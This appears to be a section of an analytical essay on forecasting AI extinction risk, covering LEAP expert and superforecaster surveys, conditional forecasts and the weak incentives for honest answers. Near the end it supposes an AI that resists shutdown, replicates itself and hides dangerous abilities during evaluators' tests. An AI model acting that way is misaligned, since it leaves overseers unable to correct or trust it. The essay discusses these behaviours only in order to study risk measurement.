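*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in November 2025 with 339 computer scientists, economists and other specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Researchers can repeat questions to the same people to see how their forecasts change in response to events.

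The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that experts and superforecasters gave in summer 2025 and spring 2026. For the first repeated question, they rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

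The gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. Months of argument in the tournament and the 2023 debate had brought hardly any convergence on extinction. Watching AI improve may be more persuasive than reading about it, although people can agree that AI will be very important and still disagree about whether it will cause human extinction.

Even frequent surveys barely kept pace with AI. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a model from Anthropic at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

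Forecasts about mathematics were just as inaccurate. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts surveyed in August and September 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. This happened about a year later. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that as late as summer 2026, top forecasters put the chance of AI solving one that year at only 5%. He argues that skilled people and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though some experts he spoke to don't think AI is unusual in this respect.

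The survey most relevant to extinction ran in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates of the chance that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about how fast AI progresses up to 2030. The last row shows the experts' estimate without either assumption.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
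|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Not specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

"Rapid" means AI that can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. If an expert gives this a 25% chance, learning the speed of progress removes about 4% of their uncertainty about a catastrophe by 2100, slightly more than the best 2030 question from the interviews. Capability can therefore be a useful indicator if the threshold is high enough. In the 2023 debate, more modest advances, such as AI writing popular apps, did not change the worried group's median estimate and barely changed the sceptics'.

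The figures aren't estimates of extinction. Because LEAP asks different people, they also don't show that experts have become less worried since 2022, when the tournament's AI experts gave a median of 12% for a catastrophe of this size by 2100. LEAP's experts also expect large benefits from rapid progress. In the next survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, their median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 was 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress.

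Language models can now answer such questions far more often than people can. Since September 2026 the institute has published forecasts from four leading models. At launch, their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.47%. The models also predict what the top score on an index of AI capabilities will be in six months. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimated probability of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

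This makes it possible to check within months whether forecasts change as predicted. The organisers would have to ask the same models again, because the published forecast always uses the highest-scoring models and could change just because new models had replaced old ones. Models may also be worse at conditional questions. Alexander reports that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still think models trail the best superforecasters.

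### The link to extinction is unpaid

An organiser can reward an honest forecast of whether evaluators will find a dangerous ability, but has no way to reward an honest answer about how much that finding would raise the risk of extinction. A campaigner could truthfully give the finding a 30% chance, collect her payment, and then exaggerate by claiming that it would raise the risk to 80%. Her overall estimate of the risk must then be at least 24% (0.3 × 80%), so the organiser can catch her if she also claims it is 10%, but not if she exaggerates consistently.

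Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast four of the indicators from the interviews, and then extinction by 2100 with and without each one. Scoring the indicator forecasts gives people an ordinary incentive to be honest, but forecasters can only be rewarded for their extinction forecasts if humanity survives, so they again do best by saying zero.

Even people with no wish to mislead find it hard to judge how an early indicator should change their estimate of the risk. Participants in the 2023 debate answered two nearly identical versions of the question about evaluators. After ten minutes' thought, the worried group's median risk was 20% if evaluators found the dangerous abilities and 12% if they didn't. After about an hour, the figures were 25% and 23%. On a question about AI causing two increasingly deadly disasters, the group's median risk if it happened was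 37% in the quick version and 17% in the longer one. Their starting point was 25%, so the same kind of event was associated with a higher risk in the quick version and a lower risk in the longer one.

Both reactions are defensible. Early disasters would show that AI is dangerous, but they might also frighten governments into acting. Some worried participants thought a discovery by evaluators would be reassuring, because it would mean the tests worked. People may also picture different events. If forecasters are asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down, a worried one might imagine an AI that defies powerful governments, while a sceptic might imagine a minor incident that barely meets the definition. Organisers should ask forecasters for the reason behind each link as well as the number.

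### What is easy to measure, and what people can manipulate

Tests of an AI system's abilities produce clear scores, but there is no agreed measure of how likely it is to turn against people, and this affects which questions get asked. McCaslin and colleagues classified popular questions on forecasting sites and found that 48% were about faster AI progress and only 7% were about harm from AI. For the interview questions, the figures were 36% and 20%.

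Questions about danger need definitions, but a definition can exclude events that the question was meant to capture. In the 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, and the question covered only initial releases. An official who updated only on the formal answer would have ignored an event that was almost exactly what the question was about.

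The question about evaluators has a similar weakness, because "autonomously replicates" could mean that a model copies itself onto a rented server or that it breaks into a guarded data centre, which is much harder. Evaluators could announce the first when models were still far from being able to do the second.

Once a government uses an indicator to decide policy, companies have a reason to manipulate the indicator. They could train their models to do well on a published test without making them safer, or withhold results. One indicator that the sceptics found informative is whether developers will try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power. A company could avoid triggering this indicator by recklessly keeping a worrying model running instead of shutting it down. Manipulation would be harder if outside evaluators ran the tests and kept some of them secret until they had run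 them.

### Catastrophe without warning

A sudden catastrophe might happen without any of the chosen indicators occurring first. In the worked example, 4 of the 10 percentage points of extinction risk come from futures in which the indicator never occurs. If 2030 passes without the indicator, the forecaster's estimate should therefore fall from 10% to 5.7%, which is still a very high chance of extinction.

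A forecaster should be less reassured when evaluators find nothing if they can miss what they are looking for. An AI system capable of evading shutdown might also be capable of hiding that ability during a test. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of human extinction at 10%, and would raise it to 20% if evaluators found such a system by 2030. If there is a 30% chance that the system exists by then, but evaluators would detect it only half the time, they have a 15% chance of finding it. If they find nothing, her estimate should fall only to (10% − 0.15 × 20%) / 0.85, or about 8.2%.

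The warning also needs to come early. If it came only weeks before the catastrophe, governments would have little time to act, and the distortion from late payment would return.
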